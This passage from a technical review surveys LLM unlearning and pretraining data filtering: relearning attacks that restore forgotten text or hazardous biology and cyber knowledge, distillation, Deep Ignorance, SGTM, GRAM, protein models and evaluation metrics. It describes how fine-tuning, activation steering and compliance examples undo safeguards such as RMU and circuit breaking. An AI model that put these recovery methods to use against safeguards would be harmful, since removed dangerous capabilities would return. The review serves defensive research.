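They also compared these models with models that had learned the replies and then lost them, through unlearning or because the signal was withdrawn. Starting from the same level of play in check, the models that had never had the signal needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens. The models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered even when they trained only on other positions. Their score for legal replies reached 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps, while the score of models without earlier training on the skill moved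 by less than 0.03. The token ratio was smaller for grammar in web text (0.8 to 2.7), where unlearning had not reduced the skill to the level of a model that never had the signal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models treated with RMU needed 1.5 to 13 times fewer tokens to regain a domain than models trained on filtered data, depending on the filtering method.

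Models that start from different accuracies are also hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved each model repeatedly during unlearning, retrained every saved version, and compared versions that started from nearly the same accuracy.

### General facts that bring back exact text

Early relearning tests mostly retrained models on the forget set itself. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained models on text that didn't contain the answers, and called the resulting recovery "benign relearning".

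In their best-known case, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, and then made it unlearn the excerpt. Next they trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing nothing from the excerpt. They tested the model on 15 passages of 80 words each, giving it the first half and comparing its continuation with the novel. The overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, had fallen after unlearning but rose considerably after training on the general facts, especially for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. Some continuations repeated the book word for word.

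The rise in ROUGE-L would be weak evidence by itself. Once a model stops producing gibberish and writes about Hogwarts again, its output will share more words with the novel, whether or not it has retained the passage. The exact repetitions are more convincing, because nobody could work out the novel's wording from a list of facts about its characters. The team reported a similar recovery in a hazardous domain after training on general public information.

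A smaller experiment suggests how this can happen. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They retrained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony", so the retraining data never showed "Mark" following it. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 97% of tests if it had appeared five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the link between them intact, so restoring the first name brought back the second.

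Retraining on English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, compared with 20% for lists of women's names and 9% for gibberish. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to what the model has forgotten.

### Sentence form and topic

BLUR, a 2025 benchmark from Hu's group, took this further by sorting retraining texts by topic. Recovery seemed stronger when the topic was closer to the forgotten material. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR used only one pass through each text, so larger texts gave the model more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score during the run, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry.

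Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To test this, they made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of retraining questions. The examples below use invented authors, but the similarity scores are averages for the real TOFU questions and answers.

| Set | Example question | Similarity to the test set |
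|---|---|---|
| Test set | What is the full name of the author born in Lisbon in 1950? | – |
| Same topic | In which city was Mara Quintel born? | 0.23 |
| Same form | What is the full name of the author born in Oslo in 1962? | 0.45 |

The similarity of two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ depends on how many single-character changes turn one into the other:

$$1-\frac{\text{changes needed}}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

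"Born in 1950" and "born in 1975" each have 12 characters and differ by two changes, so their similarity is about 0.83.

Same-form questions recovered more names than same-topic questions after all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same-topic questions brought back no names, however long it ran, while the same-form questions brought names back within a few steps. After SCRUB, another unlearning method, the same-form questions restored all the forgotten names. As a control, Yoon and colleagues retrained a model that had been trained without the ten authors. It gave none of their names after 11, 23, 35 or 47 steps on either set, even though the same-topic questions often contain the full names.

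Yoon and colleagues attribute the return of forgotten names to the template that most answers follow, such as "The full name of the author is". Only the last few words of such an answer state the fact. Gradient ascent can raise the loss on the whole answer by making the template improbable, with little effect on the probability of the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the two parts separately and found that the template's share of the loss grew as unlearning went on. Retraining on other authors' names then makes the template probable again, and the model can again produce the forgotten name.

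If that is right, unlearning from varied sentences should work better. When GPT-4o paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the similarity between the forget set and the same-form questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, retraining on same-form questions no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, averaging 0.31 on the remaining authors instead of 0.16.

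Form may not fully explain the recovery. The same-form questions also ask for the same kind of answer as the test and go from a birthplace to a name, whereas the same-topic questions often go from a name to a detail. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of wording. The link between form and recovery in the BLUR data is also weak, since the similarity scores for Harry Potter were 0.19 for text about Harry, 0.18 for text about wizards and 0.18 for the Latin filler. But the explanation fits an odd result from Hu and colleagues' lists of names. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair in only 9% of tests, no more often than gibberish did, even though it contained the crucial name.

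A failed relearning test may therefore mean only that the tester chose the wrong text. In Chen and colleagues' larger Llama model, with 3 billion weights, extraction strength after RMU was 0.054, slightly below the reference's 0.064. Training on retained data raised it only to 0.123, but training on both retained and forgotten data raised it to 0.755, compared with 0.082 for the reference under the same training.

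Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect such gaps. In a simple layer, training changes each weight in proportion to the activation entering it. If unlearning has altered weights that are active only on the forgotten material, training on other text will barely change them. A tester who has retrained the model only on encyclopaedia-style articles about the removed subject should also try questions in the format the developer used for unlearning. Deeb and Roger's split handles this well because its retraining and test questions share a format.

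It also helps to measure recovery throughout retraining, because it can peak early. In one of Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiments, success fell after 40 steps.

### Matching the outputs of a model that never learned

The unlearned models discussed so far differed from the reference in both their answers and their weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making the answers match exactly would also make the knowledge hard to relearn. To give unlearning the most favorable conditions, the researchers trained small models from scratch, so that they had a true reference, and then used that reference as the teacher.

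The language experiment used an original model with 100 million weights, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model trained on the English alone. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The reference model was trained for the same number of steps, but with ordinary English text in place of multiplication and division.

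They then used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another's predictions. At each point in a text, the student lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_{w}P_{\text{reference}}(w)\log\frac{P_{\text{reference}}(w)}{P_{\text{student}}(w)},$$

which is zero only if both models give every possible next token $w$ the same probability. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to imitate the reference on the forgotten domain as well as on the retained one, until the divergence was close to zero.

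Lee and colleagues trained both students and the reference on the forgotten domain for 500 steps at several learning rates. The student that started from the original weights learned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the reference. The student that started from random weights learned at almost the same speed as the reference.

Before this last training, all three models gave nearly the same outputs, so a test of answers or probabilities could hardly have told them apart. The two students had the same teacher, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from their starting weights. Imperfect imitation is an unlikely explanation, because the student with random starting weights also imitated the reference imperfectly but did not learn Korean as fast. Imitation had trained the other student to produce outputs like those of a model without Korean, but left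 in place much of what makes Korean easy to learn.

This is a problem for any definition of unlearning that compares only outputs. The prediction distance that Yu, He and colleagues used would be close to zero for both students. The gap underlying TOFU's forget quality would also be close to zero if a method matched the reference this well on TOFU's questions. The stricter definition of exact unlearning avoids the problem because it compares distributions over whole models, including their weights. In practice, the experiment supports the proposal by Yoon, Jun and No to train the unlearned model and the reference further and compare them again.

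The models were small, and the forgotten domain was a whole language or two kinds of arithmetic. Half of the original language model's training text was Korean, so its weights must have adapted extensively to Korean. A single fact, such as a birth year, would leave a much smaller trace, and the experiment doesn't show how much faster a model would relearn it.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the perfect teacher with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning methods. Randomly initialized students trained to imitate these models again relearned far more slowly than the unlearned models themselves, in some cases almost as slowly as the reference. How well a student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Its student resisted relearning less well than the student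 of a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3% on the same tasks.

Training a new student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights partway:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights it replaces. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. To score the result, they placed its performance after relearning on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model's and 1 is the reference's. Higher values of $\alpha$ brought the score closer to 1 but required more training. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as the reference, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost of retraining.

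On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion weights, and a milder setting. The procedure slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. They suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training did. They also had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so they could not compare the student's relearning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

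## Models trained without the domain: Deep Ignorance and later studies

Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch on data that excludes a domain, but O'Brien and colleagues did so for *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in 2025 and then at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their $476,000 computing contract covered a series of models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained the baseline model on an unfiltered collection of text and the others on the same collection after filtering out documents related to biological threats.

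The filter uses a list of about 6,000 keywords and flags any document that contains at least two of them. The strong version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak version works the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checks the flagged documents first, so it removes only 5.0% of documents. On a labelled sample, the keyword list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The filter therefore removed a good deal of ordinary biology along with the material that O'Brien's team wanted to exclude.

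### Questions without answer options

The right answer to many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed from the options alone. Someone who always chose the longest option would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger language models the four options without the question, and the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. A model with little knowledge of the subject can therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

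All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing them. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The team set the 405 aside as shortcut questions and used the other 868 as a stricter multiple-choice test.

They also added fill-in (cloze) questions, which don't include the answer options. As in Shone and Dunlap's study, the software compares the probabilities of the written-out answers, here adjusted for length. A model asked where Mara Quintel was born would not be given Lisbon alongside Porto and Madrid, so it couldn't compare the options and pick the one that looked most like a right answer. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

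These are the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Shortcut questions | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| Stricter multiple-choice test | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Fill-in questions | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

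On the fill-in questions, both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, which would score between 22.4% and 27.6% in 95% of attempts. On the stricter multiple-choice test they scored 34% and 35%, clearly above guessing. Either they had some knowledge of the domain, or they could still use shortcuts to answer some questions.

The published figures suggest that shortcuts explain a good part of it. By definition, the three models that saw only the options answered all 405 shortcut questions correctly. Subtracting those from their totals shows that they also answered 27% to 34% of the remaining 868 correctly without seeing the questions. The best of them therefore did about as well on the stricter test as a filtered model that could read the questions. The comparison is rough, because these larger models know some biology and may recognise a true statement among the options.

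In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on documents rewritten to contain false biology. These documents should not have taught the right answers, but they often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

Fill-in questions are also limited by their difficulty. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, which left little room to detect partial knowledge in a filtered model. Llama 3.1, a stronger model of similar size, scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test but 46.3% on the fill-in version. A filtered model that scores at chance on these questions may still be able to answer easier ones about the subject.

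A filtered model might also score poorly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the keyword filter. Both gained about two points on the stricter test, and the gap of almost ten points between them stayed the same. The low scores therefore reflect missing knowledge much more than unfamiliarity with the format.

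The measured effect of filtering depends heavily on the test. The weak filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the stricter multiple-choice test and 84% of it on the fill-in questions. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% reduction on a similar measure.

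The filtered models also provide a rough estimate of the reference score that WMDP lacks, about 40% on the full set of biology questions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, RMU lowered Zephyr's score to 29.3%, even though Zephyr started higher than the unfiltered model here. A Zephyr that had never learned the domain would probably have scored above 29.3%, so the low score looks more like a sign of disrupted answers than of ignorance.

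General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model has a higher average than the baseline almost entirely because it scored 54.1% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the baseline scored 47.1%. Training on multiple-choice documents also changed LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points, so the test seems sensitive to many things, and the higher average is weak evidence that filtering helped.

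### Training on 300 million tokens

Unlike an unlearned model, a filtered model has little knowledge to recover. If it improves after training on text about the domain, it is mostly learning the material for the first time, so the test measures how much training would reverse the effect of filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models for up to 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens of text from the domain. The longest run in the ten earlier studies they list was 3,000 steps. For comparison, they tested unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes the unwanted subject. Before retraining, the circuit-breaking models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on fill-in questions, so neither approach was clearly better.

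The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training on the domain as the circuit-breaking models did. Training on general text unrelated to biology also undid circuit breaking quickly, but did not change the filtered models' scores. The second result is more informative because unrelated text can't teach the domain. The circuit-breaking models must still have had the knowledge, while the filtered models had little for the training to bring out.

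In another attack, O'Brien's team used one set of questions to find a change to a model's activations that would make it answer correctly, then tried the change on other questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but had no similar effect on their fill-in scores. The team suspects that the models had become better at choosing among options, which again makes the fill-in score the safer measure of knowledge.

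Deep Ignorance acknowledges that 300 million tokens of further training is a small amount. It is about 0.05% of the text the models originally trained on, and anyone equipped to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The paper suggests that finding good text would be harder, since even WMDP's harmless proxies were expensive to produce, but it adds that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to how well it works.

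### What filtering leaves in place

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt. They asked 1,000 new questions, with and without a passage containing the answer. Given the passage, both the filtered models and the baseline did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the passage, but none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the passage, so the test shows that filtered models can find an answer in a text, but not whether they can reason about unfamiliar material as well as a model that has studied the subject.

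Filtering also seems to work much less well for tendencies than for facts. Another team had trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. O'Brien's team fine-tuned both on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then scored their compliance with new ones. The filtered model scored 0.56 and the unfiltered one 0.55. When the team instead put examples of compliance in the prompt, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 against 0.67 for the unfiltered one.

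Deep Ignorance suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, and fails for behaviour that requires no particular facts. If that is right, a broad skill such as mathematical reasoning would be hard to filter out, because many kinds of text help to teach it. The study did not test such a skill.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

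A model still learns from any unwanted documents that a filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, looked for a method that would tolerate such mistakes. They let the model train on the unwanted domain but steer what it learns there into a small set of weights that the developer can delete afterwards.

Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a few weights $\theta_f$ in each layer for the unwanted domain and leaves the rest, $\theta_r$, for everything else. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to the domain, only the reserved weights change. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the loss, the gradient used for the update is

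$$\big(\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L},\;0\big).$$

On text labelled harmless, the model predicts with $\theta_f$ set to zero, so it learns to work without the reserved weights. Text without a confident label trains all the weights as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

To see how well this copes with missing labels, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. Shilov's team calls the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

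$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007.$$

A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from every document the filter misses. The low figure probably arose because the labelled Spanish text had already made the reserved weights good at Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those same weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

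The second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter in this study removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. SGTM needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

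The team then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The original collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM and strictly filtered models therefore needed about two thirds of that amount, which is not far from learning the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth.

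All these results are measurements of loss. A model that has lost weights may simply avoid biological words, which would raise its loss without showing that it had forgotten any biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore corrected each model's overall preference for particular tokens before scoring. They also checked that the loss had risen across many biology tokens, not just a few extreme ones. But their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so nobody knows how an SGTM model of useful size would answer questions.

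### GRAM

A hospital laboratory may need a model that knows virology, while the general public gets one that doesn't. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get many such versions from one training run.

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive domain to every layer. If $E_1$ is the shared part of the layer and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

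$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always changes the virology module but changes the shared weights only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology should end up in the module. With four modules, the developer can choose among 16 combinations.

Roland's team measured the results as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on a subject. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 100,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did after 60,000. The compute ratio is then 0.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the GRAM model predicts virology text as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

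In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, a filtered model had a ratio of 0.65 on one of the topics it had never trained on, and GRAM with that topic's module off had 0.61. On topics that stayed in, the two methods averaged 0.96 and 0.95. Zero is the wrong target for this measure too, because predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes ordinary English, which a model can learn from the other stories.

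The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. GRAM again came close to filtering, both before and after brief relearning on about half a million tokens. The same relearning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM was clearly better than filtering at removing the domains, with an average ratio of 0.60 on them against 0.85 for filtering.

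For both GRAM and filtering, the gap between models with and without a domain widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models also seemed to resist relearning better, but this is harder to interpret because the relearning test used half a million tokens for every model. As Roland and colleagues point out, that is a much smaller share of a large model's training than of a small one's. They also ran each method only once at the two largest sizes.

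The evaluations of GRAM do not establish how much a model can still do. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the work, notes that they measure next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. Roland and colleagues reply that loss usually predicts such performance well. But loss on virology papers averages over grammar, stock phrases and specialist facts, so two models with the same loss could answer virology questions very differently. The test passages were new to the models, so the evaluations measure more than recitation, but they did not require a model to use a fact to reach a conclusion. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

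Whether GRAM removes knowledge or only suppresses it depends on what the developer releases. Turning a module up from zero to full strength fully restores its capability. If a company keeps the module on its own servers and switches it off for most users, the full model still has the knowledge, and the company is only controlling access to it. Deleting the module before publishing the weights comes close to removing the knowledge.

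### Protein models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several academic partners have tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. They can't recite a passage or state a fact, so testers have to measure what the models can do.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all kinds of protein and some without proteins from viruses. They compared the models on three tasks:

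- predicting hidden letters in proteins that the model had not seen
- ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, which the team checked against laboratory measurements
- predicting which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds

The third task uses a probe because the models cannot output their predictions directly. The first task is close to what the models were trained on, but the other two measure abilities the models were not trained for.

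Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins in all three tasks and had little effect on other proteins. For the largest models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) fell by 0.124 on viral proteins. The probe's precision on viral proteins fell by only 2.8 percentage points, so the models could apparently learn much of what they needed for that task from other proteins.

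Filtering reduced capability more in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 at ranking mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered models improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. In the smaller models, filtering made no clear difference to ranking viral mutations, probably because even the unfiltered versions were poor at it. Maiwald and colleagues note that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* had also found that filtering had a greater effect on larger language models.

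Further training on the excluded kind of protein then restored performance in predicting letters and ranking mutations, at every model size. The team puts the computing cost for the largest model at less than $80. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The retraining restored a basis for learning related tasks as well as the scores. The team gave the unfiltered, filtered and recovered models the same additional training on laboratory measurements, a form of fine-tuning elicitation. On new viral proteins, the recovered model then scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model was 0.063 behind.

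An earlier study of biological models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also reports that fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases, and that simple linear probes could detect relevant signals in the models' existing activations. A filtered model may therefore have gained some latent capability in the excluded domain from permitted data.

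### Why durability seemed to differ

The amounts of training involved were similar in the language models of *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering seemed durable, and in the protein models, where it seemed fragile. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 13 exaFLOPs, or 13 billion billion operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to recover fully. Relative to the original training, filtering was more durable in the protein models, which needed up to 1.4 billion tokens, or about 0.4%, compared with roughly 0.05% for the language models.

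The two teams reached different conclusions largely because they judged filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with methods applied after training, and it did very well because those methods fail far sooner. Maiwald and colleagues considered the cost of undoing the filter. They estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the language-model safeguard with less than $100 of computation.

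That condition is probably the most important difference. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so the cost estimate for the protein models leaves out the work of finding and preparing it. For language models, that work could cost far more than the computation.

The choice of measure may also matter. *DETER* (2026) describes language models of up to about a billion weights, trained on text without medical content. The largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text after only 0.10 million tokens of retraining. When the developers also trained the model against medical knowledge during pretraining, matching that loss took 2.09 million tokens, which the paper still calls a small amount. But 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, hardly enough to teach a model the facts of medicine. The filtered model more likely learned how medical writers phrase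 things, which lowers the loss without adding much knowledge.

The same explanation would fit the much larger figure for Wikipedia, where the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens. Wikipedia's biology articles look much like its other articles, so a model trained on the rest of Wikipedia can gain little from learning their style. The studies also differ in model size, subject and filter, and none has tested the explanation directly. The explanation doesn't account for the protein results, because the largest protein model needed less computation to recover its ability to rank mutations than to recover its ability to predict letters.

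The protein study is limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, used a single model design, and had no way to convert the scores into a level of risk. The models learned little about the excluded virus families from the remaining ones, so someone without the excluded data would have found the filter harder to undo. The researchers therefore suggest that developers combine filtering with controls on access to the data or the model.

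## Checking the tests on models whose knowledge is known

Researchers who filter a domain out of the training data know what their model never learned, but nobody knows what is left in an ordinary unlearned model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that testers usually have to rely on indirect measures with no true answer to compare them with. Some teams have therefore built models whose knowledge they know in advance, to check whether a test misses knowledge that a model has or seems to find knowledge that it lacks.

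### Scoring the metrics

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, checked 12 metrics on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, using TOFU's 400 questions about twenty invented authors. They trained 60 versions of the model, thirty of them on the facts about these authors, taken from the original answers, paraphrased answers or biographies. The other thirty were trained without these facts. Some of these were trained on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of celebrities, so that a metric couldn't succeed by measuring only familiarity with the style of the text.

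They call their first criterion faithfulness and measure it as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.79, so it put about one pair in five in the wrong order. A rescaled version of the truth ratio did best, at 0.95.

The other criterion, robustness, concerns models that a metric has already passed as unlearned. Dorna and colleagues collected about 400 models treated with eight unlearning methods and left out those that had lost more than 20% of their general performance. They then changed the models and measured again. Rounding the weights to four bits can't add knowledge, so a score that rises afterwards suggests that the metric had missed something. They calculate

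$$Q=\min\left(\frac{\text{score before rounding}}{\text{score after rounding}},\,1\right).$$

Training on the forget set does add knowledge, so for that change they compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\,1\right).$$

If the score rises by 0.2 in the reference model and by 0.5 in the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.4, and the unlearned model probably retained knowledge that the metric failed to detect. The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness with harmonic means because a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust but useless.

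| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

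Exact memorisation is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the preceding tokens. This metric and extraction strength did best overall, although both measure exact wording. None of the 12 metrics requires a model to reason with a fact, so the ranking shows which of them best detects that a model has trained on text about the authors, but shows little about what the model can do with that knowledge.

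The thirty models that had learned the facts had never gone through unlearning, so a high faithfulness score shows that a metric detects knowledge nobody has tried to suppress. The robustness scores come closer to the real problem, but nobody knows for certain what those 400 models retained, and each metric was scored on a different selection of them because only the models that passed it counted. Dorna and colleagues also tried reading answers from a middle layer, but nearly every metric then scored close to 1, so the results didn't show which was better.

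The choice of metrics can reverse a comparison of unlearning methods. When the team combined scores for memorisation, privacy and general performance, SimNPO came first of eight methods and gradient difference came last, with 0.009 out of 1. When they left out privacy, gradient difference came first with 0.87. Its score for forgetting was 0.97, far above the 0.31 of the reference model, which never saw the authors. The privacy score compares each model with the reference and penalises that excess.

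All these results come from one small model and one set of invented authors. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called the existing benchmarks weak measures of progress.

### Scores tied to one set of answers

TOFU's forget quality depends on the probability a model assigns to one fixed set of answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn two of TOFU's fictional authors. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, yet in the examples they print, the model still gave the original answers word for word. When they calculated forget quality from the original answers instead of TOFU's paraphrases, it was −31.05.

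A forget quality of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model still clearly fails the test for being unlearned. But a researcher comparing two methods, or two settings of one method, could easily mistake the change in score for progress and prefer the one that moved the score without removing the answers.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a case in which gradient ascent lowered the probability of an answer about an invented author from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20 and the truth ratio from 0.63 to 0.34. The model's output still included the key word, "English", the language the author writes in. English is also the obvious guess, so this example is better evidence against the scores than for retained knowledge.

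Cho and colleagues propose comparing everything a model might answer. Their measure, functional alignment for distributional equivalence (FADE), samples 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the reference, and checks how likely each model finds the other's answers. For a question $c$ and answers $x$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}{P_{\text{unl}}(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{unl}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{unl}}(x\mid c)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right],$$

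which is zero if the two models answer in the same way. Training involves chance, so the realistic target is the distance between two reference models trained with different random seeds.

One question was about the profession of an invented author's father. Reference models that were never trained on text about him gave plausible answers, such as dermatologist, photographer or accountant, and different reference models favoured many of the same ones. The unlearned models gave all of these answers very low probabilities. They repeated one word, produced gibberish or declined to answer, though one also suggested civil engineer. None of the five methods came near the target, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from it as unlearning went on.

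A large distance is good evidence against a claim that a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, but poor evidence that the knowledge remains, because gibberish and refusals increase the distance just as leaked answers do. A small distance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. One of the students that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained by distillation closely matched the reference's outputs but still relearned Korean much faster.

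### LACUNA

A model's outputs can't show whether an unlearning method changed the weights that hold the knowledge. To check this, a tester has to know which weights those are. Finding them with an existing search method would be circular, because the test would only measure agreement with that method. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by choosing which weights would hold the knowledge before the model learned it.

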